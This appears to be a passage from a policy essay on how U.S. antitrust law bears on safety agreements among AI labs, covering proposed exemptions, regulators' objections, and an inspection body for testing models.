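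Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, under which a court examines an agreement's overall effect on competition. To remove any doubt, the law creating shared liability could include an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One argued that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, the labs would need to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by making products more trustworthy.

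An exemption also faces political resistance, though senators have tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). When AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration's suspicion has some basis, since shared liability would give established labs a reason to keep out poorly funded newcomers whose disasters they might have to pay for.

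Much safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave the labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. For example, they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned project.

An inspection body would be easier to defend than an agreement on release dates. It could test every lab's models against published standards, keep the technical details confidential and let each lab decide when to launch. But if it could deny insurance to a lab that failed, established members might use that power against a new competitor. Letting labs appeal to someone outside the industry would reduce that danger.
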